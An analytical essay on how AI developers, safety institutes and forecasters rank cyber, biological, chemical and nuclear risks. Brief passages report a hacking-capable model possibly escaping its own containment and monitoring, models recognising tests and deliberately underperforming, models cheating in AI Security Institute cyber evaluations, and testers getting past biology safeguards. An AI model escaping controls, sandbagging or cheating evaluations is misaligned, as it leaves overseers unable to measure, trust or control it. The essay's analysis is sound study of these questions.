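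*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* nevertheless reports material uplift for radiological weapons in Amazon's trial, and for none of the other three CBRN types. It defines material uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale. Judging the AI-assisted plans on paper, experts gave the radiological ones about a 21% chance of causing at least 100 casualties, compared with 11% for the chemical plans and 2.6% for the biological ones. After Amazon changed the model, a repeat of the test no longer found uplift above the threshold.

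Radiological devices could reasonably be ranked first if "first" means the first CBRN weapon that AI helps a novice to plan. They might also meet California's standard of $1 billion in property damage if an attacker contaminated an expensive district. They would be very unlikely to kill the thousands of people that OpenAI's definition requires, although a large enough clean-up could meet its economic test. A single forecast for "nuclear and radiological" weapons is hard to interpret because it combines nuclear weapons, which are extremely deadly and very difficult to get, with radiological devices, which are much less deadly and much easier to get.

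Sabotaging a nuclear power station falls somewhere in between. The attacker doesn't have to steal or make anything, and an attack could release far more radiation than a device carried in a van. The specialists Lackner and Kara consulted treated sabotage as a priority alongside theft. But the attacker would have to get past several independent layers of physical and computer security, and hacking skill alone might not be enough because plants often keep their critical control systems disconnected from outside networks.

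## How AI developers have ranked the domains since 2023

The large AI developers have not published a ranking of cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risk. But their frameworks set thresholds for some of these domains and not others, and they have announced when their models reached those thresholds. According to these announcements, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the lower thresholds first in biology, while OpenAI's models reached its highest threshold first in cyber. The developers have rated chemical risk together with biological risk, and they have never announced that a model reached a threshold for nuclear weapons alone.

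In the table, "precautionary" marks a rule-out decision. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a stronger set of safeguards. An "alert" means a Google model did well enough on early-warning tests to suggest that it might be near a threshold.

| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Level declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | CBRN | Medium |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | Cyber | Medium |
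| By June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | ASL-3 (precautionary) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High (precautionary) |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High (precautionary) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1 (precautionary), below CB-2 |
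| August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical not ruled out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High (precautionary) |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Cyber | Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Biology and chemistry | High |

### OpenAI's first framework

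In the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity and CBRN as separate categories, alongside persuasion and the ability of models to act on their own. Each category had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI called its definitions of the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

Nuclear weapons had the same formal status as biological ones, but OpenAI was already less worried about them. It wrote that AI enabling people with basic training to create CBRN threats would call for drastic action, especially in biology and chemistry, "as their material requirements are not as onerous". Material requirements are also the usual reason given for ranking nuclear last.

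OpenAI rated a model Medium for CBRN if the model gave meaningful help to existing experts who wanted to make a known weapon. It rated a model Medium for cyber if the model made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for important tasks. CBRN reached Medium first, in September 2024, when OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium for CBRN and Low for cyber. OpenAI gave its first Medium rating for cyber in February 2025, to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

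These ratings had few practical consequences, because the framework allowed the release of any model whose risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels two months later, saying they played no part in its operations.

### Why nuclear lost its place

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, gave thresholds to biology and chemistry as one category, to cyber and to AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. To stay among the tracked categories, a capability now had to create a risk that met five criteria:

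1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes through which advanced AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: the same attacker could not have done it with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

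OpenAI gives its reasons for moving nuclear weapons but does not apply its list of criteria to them. A nuclear explosion in a city would be severe and instantaneous. It would be net new if the attackers were terrorists, since no terrorist group has managed to build a bomb. It is less clear whether it would be net new if the attacker were a government that could have built one anyway. The risk's plausibility is doubtful for terrorists, who would still need fissile material, but AI might give a state real help with enrichment or with hiding its programme.

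Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a risk that is hard to measure because, as OpenAI points out, much of the necessary expertise is classified. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", which also suggests that the ability to run good tests mattered a great deal in choosing them.

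The removal is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. A company can remove the thresholds for a risk because the risk is unlikely or because the company cannot measure it, and OpenAI gave reasons of both kinds. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons, and tests whether they do. It is also researching whether a model could help build them, and would increase its safeguards in consultation with the US government if it found that one could. The abilities it is looking for include speeding up a nuclear programme "while remaining undetected", so it seems to have secret state programmes in mind as well as terrorists.

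### Changes to the thresholds

OpenAI rewrote its thresholds at the same time. The table paraphrases both versions. A model reaches a level if it meets any one of the conditions listed.

| Domain and level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Someone with basic training can create a CBRN threat, or an expert can develop a new one | A novice can create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
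| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or a model connected to equipment can make a CBRN threat without people | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model connected to equipment can make a biological threat without people |
| Cyber, High | A model can develop valuable exploits against hardened targets alone, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan | A model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
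| Cyber, Critical | A model can develop zero-day exploits across all software projects, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a goal alone | A model can develop zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a goal alone |

OpenAI made its Critical rating harder to reach in biology by removing one of the conditions that could trigger it and narrowing another. In cyber, it made the rating easier to reach by changing the threshold from "all software projects" to "many" hardened critical systems.

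The Critical rating of September 2026 depends partly on this change. Astra would almost certainly have failed a test that covered all software, since Irregular did not see it successfully attack any fully hardened target. It might still have qualified under the 2023 definition through its ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack. But OpenAI explained the rating by describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which is the condition it had relaxed.

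The change in biology has probably mattered less so far. OpenAI deleted the condition that a model lets anyone create a known threat, even without training. Astra would probably not have met that condition, because OpenAI is still unsure whether it can give enough help to people with basic training.

Cyber reached Critical before biology partly because OpenAI changed the thresholds in 2025. The newer cyber wording is more sensible, because no company could test a model against every piece of software, and an attacker who could break into many critical systems wouldn't need to break into the rest.

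### OpenAI's declarations

OpenAI predicted its first High ratings in both biology and cyber. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in July it gave ChatGPT agent that rating. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI rated it below High for cyber but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

That model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, received the rating on February 5, 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI again described the decision as precautionary, because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also rates the model High for biology, the same rating as other recent OpenAI models.

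OpenAI rated biology High about seven months before cyber, but both ratings were precautionary, so the gap between the underlying abilities could be longer or shorter. The cyber ability could even have come first, if OpenAI was quicker to take precautions in biology because it thought a mistake there would be worse.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in either domain requires protection against malicious users and stronger security for the model. For cyber, the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself when the company uses it widely in its own work. A model that is good at hacking might get around the systems meant to contain and monitor it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks. This gives OpenAI a reason to set a threshold for cyber even if no malicious user ever gains access to the model.

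On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High or below. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later.

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI is to halt further development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August the company paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it tested new protections. The rating delayed OpenAI by several weeks but did not keep the model off the market for long.

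OpenAI rated Astra High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry. The model reached the company's provisional pass marks on three of four tests related to helping novices, but on one of those three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. It failed all four new tests for Critical ability. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said laboratory trials might eventually change it. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, the company still had not determined whether its models meet the biological threshold.

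The order stayed the same for the next models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, and rated both Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The launch came two and a half months after the first Critical rating.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, also describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological ability. But when SecureBio tested an early version with the external filters off, the model rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, unlike earlier models. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The new model could therefore have made such help easier to get without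 being much more capable in biology.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating for biology but is "not so confident that they don't". He worries that they may recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them. He adds that he would be more concerned if OpenAI were not already treating the models as Critical for cyber. Those precautions help with general security, since encryption protects a model's weights from a would-be bioterrorist as well as from a hacker, but they help less with misuse, because a filter trained to spot cyberattacks would not necessarily recognise a dangerous biology question.

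### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's formal policy has always given biological weapons more prominence than cyber. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, focused on CBRN weapons as the main form of catastrophic misuse. A later version listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but did not give them a threshold like the one for CBRN. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, two months before OpenAI first gave a model a High rating for biology.

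Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber. Anthropic did not explain why. The policy kept chemical and biological weapons, with two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

OpenAI gave secrecy as a reason for removing nuclear weapons, but that would not explain Anthropic's decision very well, because Anthropic had been working with the NNSA on classified tests since 2024. Anthropic may have concluded from that work that the risk was low, or it may have decided that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material was enough of an obstacle. Because Anthropic gave no explanation, we can infer little from the removal about how dangerous the company thinks its models are in this domain.

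The removal of cyber soon looked odd, because within weeks Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders over its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber, while its chemical and biological thresholds had not led to a similar restriction.

Critics argue that cyber risk needs a threshold. When a company defines a dangerous level in advance, outsiders can check whether it has kept its word. If the company decides case by case, it might make a good decision about one model and then give in to commercial pressure over the next. A policy without a cyber threshold would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone.

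The answer to this criticism is that a cyberattack on its own is not catastrophic enough for a policy meant for the very worst outcomes. Such a policy should concentrate on events that could kill millions of people, and a company can deal with lesser dangers through its ordinary release decisions. Anthropic's comparison to COVID-19 is consistent with this argument, since hardly any cyberattack would kill on that scale.

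The answer is reasonable if we judge attacks only by how many people they kill directly. It is less convincing given OpenAI's other reason for tracking cyber, that a model good at hacking could escape the controls that protect against all the other risks. Such a model might contribute to a catastrophe in another domain even if no single cyberattack was catastrophic. The Hugging Face incident makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

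Anthropic's chemical and biological ratings continued to rise with the CB-1 decision on Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its decisions about who could use each model nevertheless suggest that cyber was the more urgent problem by the spring of 2026, although its thresholds alone would place biology and chemistry closest to the danger line.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's models set off warnings in the opposite order from OpenAI's. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines capability thresholds called *critical capability levels*. The first version had levels for biology and cyber. In February 2025 Google widened the biological category to cover all CBRN weapons, two months before OpenAI narrowed its own.

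Under Google's 2025 wording, a model reached the CBRN level if it gave a poorly resourced attacker a substantially better chance of causing mass casualties. It reached the first cyber level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google also sets lower *alert thresholds* on its tests, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the level itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold in the first half of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about each question, passed the CBRN alert threshold in August. Google concluded that neither model had reached a critical capability level, and concluded the same about Gemini 3 Pro in November.

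This order is only weak evidence that cyber was ahead. Each company chooses how far below the real threshold to set an alert, and Google could have set its cyber alert more cautiously. The two models also differed in how much reasoning they did, so part of the delay may reflect when Google released a stronger system. Still, Google's record gives reason to doubt that biology came first at every developer in 2025.

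Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covers cyber and combines chemical with biological weapons, but has no nuclear category. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria, so the two companies' agreement about nuclear weapons is not fully independent.

xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its 2025 risk management framework. It set a limit on how often a model may answer restricted requests, including requests about weapons, and aimed for fewer than one in twenty. This measures the model's refusals more than its abilities, so it can't tell us which dangerous capability arrived first.

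### Legal lists and stated fears

Documents that companies write for regulators still cover the older, broader list of weapons. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers all CBRN weapons, more than a year after OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its own tracked categories. It also uses a much lower threshold for harm, similar to the one in California's law.

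OpenAI's document lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in its heading, but nuclear weapons have little more than a nominal place in it. OpenAI sorts CBRN ability into three tiers. A model reaches the second by helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, so help with nuclear weapons would not count. The only agent named as an example in the third tier is biological. OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and will continue to research the others. The full list in the heading is better evidence of what regulators want companies to consider than of a change in OpenAI's ranking.

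Company leaders' stated fears also differ from the order of their ratings. In mid-2026, months after the first High rating for cyber and the restriction of Mythos Preview, the heads of AI laboratories signed a letter centred on biological weapons. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the open letter calling for stronger cyber defences.

Someone can sign both without contradiction, because they can expect serious cyberattacks to come first and still be more afraid of an epidemic. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its framework. It warns that a Critical model in biology could lead to "millions of deaths", with few ways for society to protect itself. It also warns of catastrophe from a Critical model in cyber, but gives no death toll.

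Signing a letter has few consequences for a laboratory head, whereas a threshold can delay a product or force the company to pay for new safeguards. But signatories can express fears that no test has yet confirmed, while a threshold covers only what the company has decided to measure. The biological letter is good evidence that the people running these companies still considered biology among the worst dangers in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they expected a biological attack before a major cyberattack.

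## How safety institutes and forecasters have ranked the domains

Government testers and independent forecasters have no AI models to sell, so their judgements are a useful check on the developers' own. Most of them haven't ranked the four domains either, and they say little about nuclear weapons. Tests by the UK's AISI suggest that models overtook human experts in biology before they reached expert level in cyber. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considering what might cause a major AI disaster named cyberattacks more often than deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

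### Government testers

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of government testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The table shows when AISI first saw a model reach each of several levels of ability.

| Date | Domain | What a model did for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Biology | Beat experts with doctorates on open-ended questions |
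| Mid-2024 | Biology and chemistry | Beat experts at troubleshooting experiments |
| Late 2024 | Biology | Wrote workable instructions for an experiment |
| Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | Beat experts at troubleshooting from images |
| 2025 | Cyber | Completed a task that normally requires ten years of experience |

Biology was ahead by about a year on these dates, but the levels aren't equivalent. A model had to beat the experts' average score on a whole set of biology questions, but complete only one expert-level cyber task, which is an easier standard. The cyber result is still closer to real harm, because a model that completes a hacking task has carried out a small attack, and answering biology questions involves no laboratory work.

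AISI's choice of scales also makes it hard to tell in which domain models are improving faster. In cyber, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, which can keep doubling indefinitely. In biology, it compares models' scores with the experts' 38%. The best models went from 40% below the experts in 2022 to 60% above them in 2025, a score of about 61%. Since scores can't exceed 100%, theirs can't double again. Cyber progress would therefore look faster on these measures even if models were improving equally quickly in both domains.

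In 2025, models struggled to combine many steps in both biology and cyber. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a *plasmid*, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. On one simulated network, they increasingly completed the easiest of an attack's first three stages but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were completing whole simulated attacks. AISI's 2026 posts describe no similar advance in biology. This is some evidence that models now handle long tasks better in cyber than in biology, although AISI may be more cautious about publishing biological results.

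AISI thinks models help more in the laboratory than Active Site does, and so is more worried. It reports that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such link between use and success at growing cells. AISI's report doesn't give the size of the effect, and the people who used the model most may have been the most determined. I therefore give more weight to Active Site's randomised trial, though the models it used are now old.

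Biology has the strongest safeguards, which affects when attackers can get a model's help. AISI tried to get two models, released six months apart, to answer forbidden biological questions. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new trick. AISI has beaten the safeguards of every system it has tested, but it usually finds this much easier on topics other than biological misuse. It says this is partly because companies can more easily block topics that have few harmless uses. Security professionals need to ask about software flaws every day, whereas few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous. If a model were equally capable in biology and hacking, an attacker would probably get its help with hacking first.

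AISI's more recent work is mostly about cyber. AISI lists about ten posts on cyber from 2026 and two on chemistry and biology, both from October 26. One of the two examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological design tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect people less. The emphasis on cyber may reflect urgency, but cyber tests are also quicker to run and easier to discuss in public.

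In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make scores too high. It has also found that letting models use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast the leading models seem to be improving, so tight limits on computing can make scores too low. As a result, there is no single reliable rate of progress even for cyber, the domain AISI has measured best.

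The US government also gives cyber special treatment. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The agencies are to use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model without advanced cyber abilities can't qualify, however good it is at biology. The agreements that CAISI, the US safety institute, has reached with the major developers cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cyber. They omit nuclear weapons, but the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested models for nuclear knowledge separately, so the omission is weak evidence of how serious the government considers the nuclear risk.

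The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, doesn't rank the hazards. But between its January 2025 and February 2026 editions, its cyber evidence came to include real attacks, while its biological evidence still consisted of tests and precautions. The 2025 edition described models as capable of cyber tasks of low to medium complexity. It also reported that new models' technical instructions for making pathogens and toxins were better than plans written by experts with doctorates. The 2026 edition reported that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in real operations, and that several developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

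In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory found more cause for concern in biology and chemistry than in cyber. Its 2025 report on frontier risks sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and red for a halt to development or release. None of the models it tested reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of them were already there. This matches the order of OpenAI's ratings that summer and has the same weakness, because the biological result again rests on being unable to rule out a risk. All of these models are also older than the ones that led to alarm about cyber in 2026.

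### Forecasts of a biological disaster

The most detailed biological forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most of them with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%.

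The institute then asked forecasters how their forecasts would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. A steady risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over ten years, and a risk of 1.5% a year amounts to about 14%.

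The 0.3% covers any epidemic that people cause, with or without AI, and the wording doesn't exclude laboratory accidents. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is closer to a measure of what AI adds, but it may reflect more than AI's ability in virology, because an expert who learned that AI had passed this test much sooner than expected would probably also conclude that AI was improving quickly in other ways.

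The answers to another scenario suggest that small differences between the forecasts mean little. The median forecast was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That ability is far more dangerous than a high score on a written test, yet the experts associated it with slightly less risk. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have treated the test score as a sign of broader progress.

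The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the influenza scenario, their forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to trick them and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasts of when biological harm will arrive therefore depend partly on what companies and governments are expected to do.

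### Forecasts of cyber harm

Forecasters of cyber harm have mostly predicted financial losses. In the ninth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

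| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress raises the 2031 figure by 52%, much less than the fivefold increase in the biological survey. But the two ratios measure different things. Cybercrime is already common, so it has less room to multiply, whereas a very unlikely epidemic can become five times as likely and still be unlikely.

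The cyber forecasts look cautious compared with the recent growth in losses, which was about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The median forecasts imply growth of about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031 in the rapid scenario and about 14% in the slow one. The median expert therefore expected growth to slow even if AI became as good as the best humans at almost everything. That could be right, since banks and police would respond and criminals might run out of easy victims. The experts were less certain than the medians suggest, and gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 in the rapid scenario.

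These forecasts provide little evidence about the kind of attack OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. Many respondents expected the losses to come mainly from deception through faked video and personalised messages, which can work without exploiting any software flaw. The total also combines many separate crimes, so it could exceed $50 billion without any single disaster.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, estimated the chance that a major cyberattack involving a language model "in some important way" would occur before 2025 (*Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, 2023). The question attracted 132 forecasters and resolved No. The last forecast was 0.4%, but such a low forecast was easy to make by the end of 2024, when almost no time was left for an attack.

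Related Metaculus forecasts can't be compared across domains to show which hazard comes first. Forecasters gave a 9% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant US blackout before 2028. They gave a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic would have infected a billion people by five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). The pandemic question describes a far larger disaster, and its deadline depends on when that AI arrives.

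### Surveys that cover several hazards

A single panel answering the same question about each domain would avoid some of these problems. Saeri and colleagues came close to this in late 2025, when they questioned their 272 experts in three rounds and let them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030 (MIT FutureTech).

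But the study can't be used to rank cyber against biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because it combines them in one category, "weapons & cyberattacks". The experts gave this category a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If the hazards are independent, 21% could mean a 20% chance from cyber and about 1% from all the weapons together, or 5% from cyber and about 17% from the weapons, which would reverse the ranking.

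Another category, "dangerous capabilities", scored 21.5% but overlaps with the first. It covers the abilities of AI systems, including hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, an accident or a system pursuing its own aims. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong in either category, so comparing the two percentages doesn't help.

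The severity scale has a gap that is particularly a problem for cyber. Saeri and colleagues describe "severe" financial harm as losses of $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm as losses of more than $100 billion. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would fit neither category, so experts who expected an attack of that size had to decide for themselves where to put their points.

Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's organisers, on why the category scored so high. He says that coding and hacking are among the areas with "the fastest growth in AI capability", and that most modern infrastructure runs on software, which gives attackers many targets. His explanation suggests that cyber accounted for much of the 21%, but he is interpreting other people's answers.

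The institute's mid-2026 survey is better evidence about the order. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

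Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents less often. This is the clearest sign that forecasters expect cyber to cause a major disaster before biological or chemical weapons do, although how often they mention a cause is only a rough guide to how likely they think it is.

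Forecasters put cyberattacks ahead even though the threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is easier for a biological or chemical attack to meet. Such an attack would need to kill only 50 people, while an ordinary cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars and kills nobody would not count. Presumably many forecasters imagined a cyberattack on hospitals, power or water that would kill people, or one that would do enormous economic damage.

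The two surveys differ sharply on how likely a disaster is. The Saeri panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030 at 21%, giving a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. The institute's experts put the chance of a disaster from any AI cause by 2031 at only about 16%. Their estimate should be the higher one, because it covers more causes and 50 deaths would be enough to count.

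Part of the gap comes from how the surveys worked. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also count intangible harms, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, as catastrophes. Even allowing for these differences, their percentages are hard to believe. The panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to each of 18 risks. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. Because the risks overlap, the panel's answers don't necessarily imply a number that high, but they are better read as measures of concern than as probabilities. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

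### The Belfer Center's predictions

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on October 15, 2026. The paper starts from the premise that an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments made it possible. It ends with two illustrative scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

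Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained some of the group's expectations in an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A "major" event means terrorism that causes harm above roughly the thresholds in California's law: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the danger to come from biology, chemistry or cyber, the three areas that companies and safety institutes mainly worry about, but doesn't say which. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

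The order could depend on whether the first attack uses a closed or an open-weight model. AISI finds that the safeguards on closed models are strongest in biology, so they should delay a biological attacker more than a hacker. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any extra filters. If the first attack uses such a model, biology loses most of that protection. Developers could try to preserve it by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this method on open-weight models of proteins and found it effective, though further training may undo it.

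The Belfer group's definition counts only terrorism, which excludes attacks by criminal gangs after money or by governments at war. Gangs and governments are responsible for much of the most damaging hacking, so a cyberattack could cause the first billion-dollar AI disaster without meeting the definition. The restriction affects chemical weapons much less, since terrorists carried out the best-known peacetime chemical attack on civilians, the Tokyo sarin attack.

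The first AI-enabled attack to kill 50 people might involve none of the four domains. In 2025 and 2026, Antonia Juelich, another co-author of the Belfer paper, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) also reports that US government investigators got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A truck bomb planned with a chatbot could meet the Belfer threshold for deaths without requiring any of the biology or chemistry skills that developers test for.

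The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* gives a historical reason to expect this. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the AI threats that experts anticipate remain hypothetical. This is a good argument against expecting terrorists to attempt a biological weapon as soon as a model could help them. It is a weaker argument against expecting cyberattacks, because the tools can be cheap and attackers lose little if an attempt fails.

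### How accurate forecasters have been

Most participants in the biological survey thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

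The participants were wrong by at least five years, seemingly because they misjudged what models could already do or nearly do. In mid-2024, AISI had seen a model beat human experts at laboratory troubleshooting, though on different questions and against a lower standard than the best team. Forecasters who underestimate current models will predict every later milestone too late, even if they are right about the speed of progress.

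The experts' own answers suggest how surprised they must have been. Let q be the chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and r the chance of an epidemic if it didn't. For anyone who gave both median answers,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If r was 0.2%, q was about 8%. The median answers may have come from different people, so this is a rough guide to what the group believed.

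The experts' numbers are a reason to think the annual risk has risen above 0.3%, but not to settle on any particular figure. I think raising it to 1.5% just because the condition has been met would be too mechanical. The experts gave that number before they knew how the models would perform in a laboratory, and Active Site's trial later found no increase in the number of novices who completed its core tasks. Leading developers have also strengthened their biological safeguards, which the experts expected to lower the risk. On the other hand, models are much better than they were in 2025.

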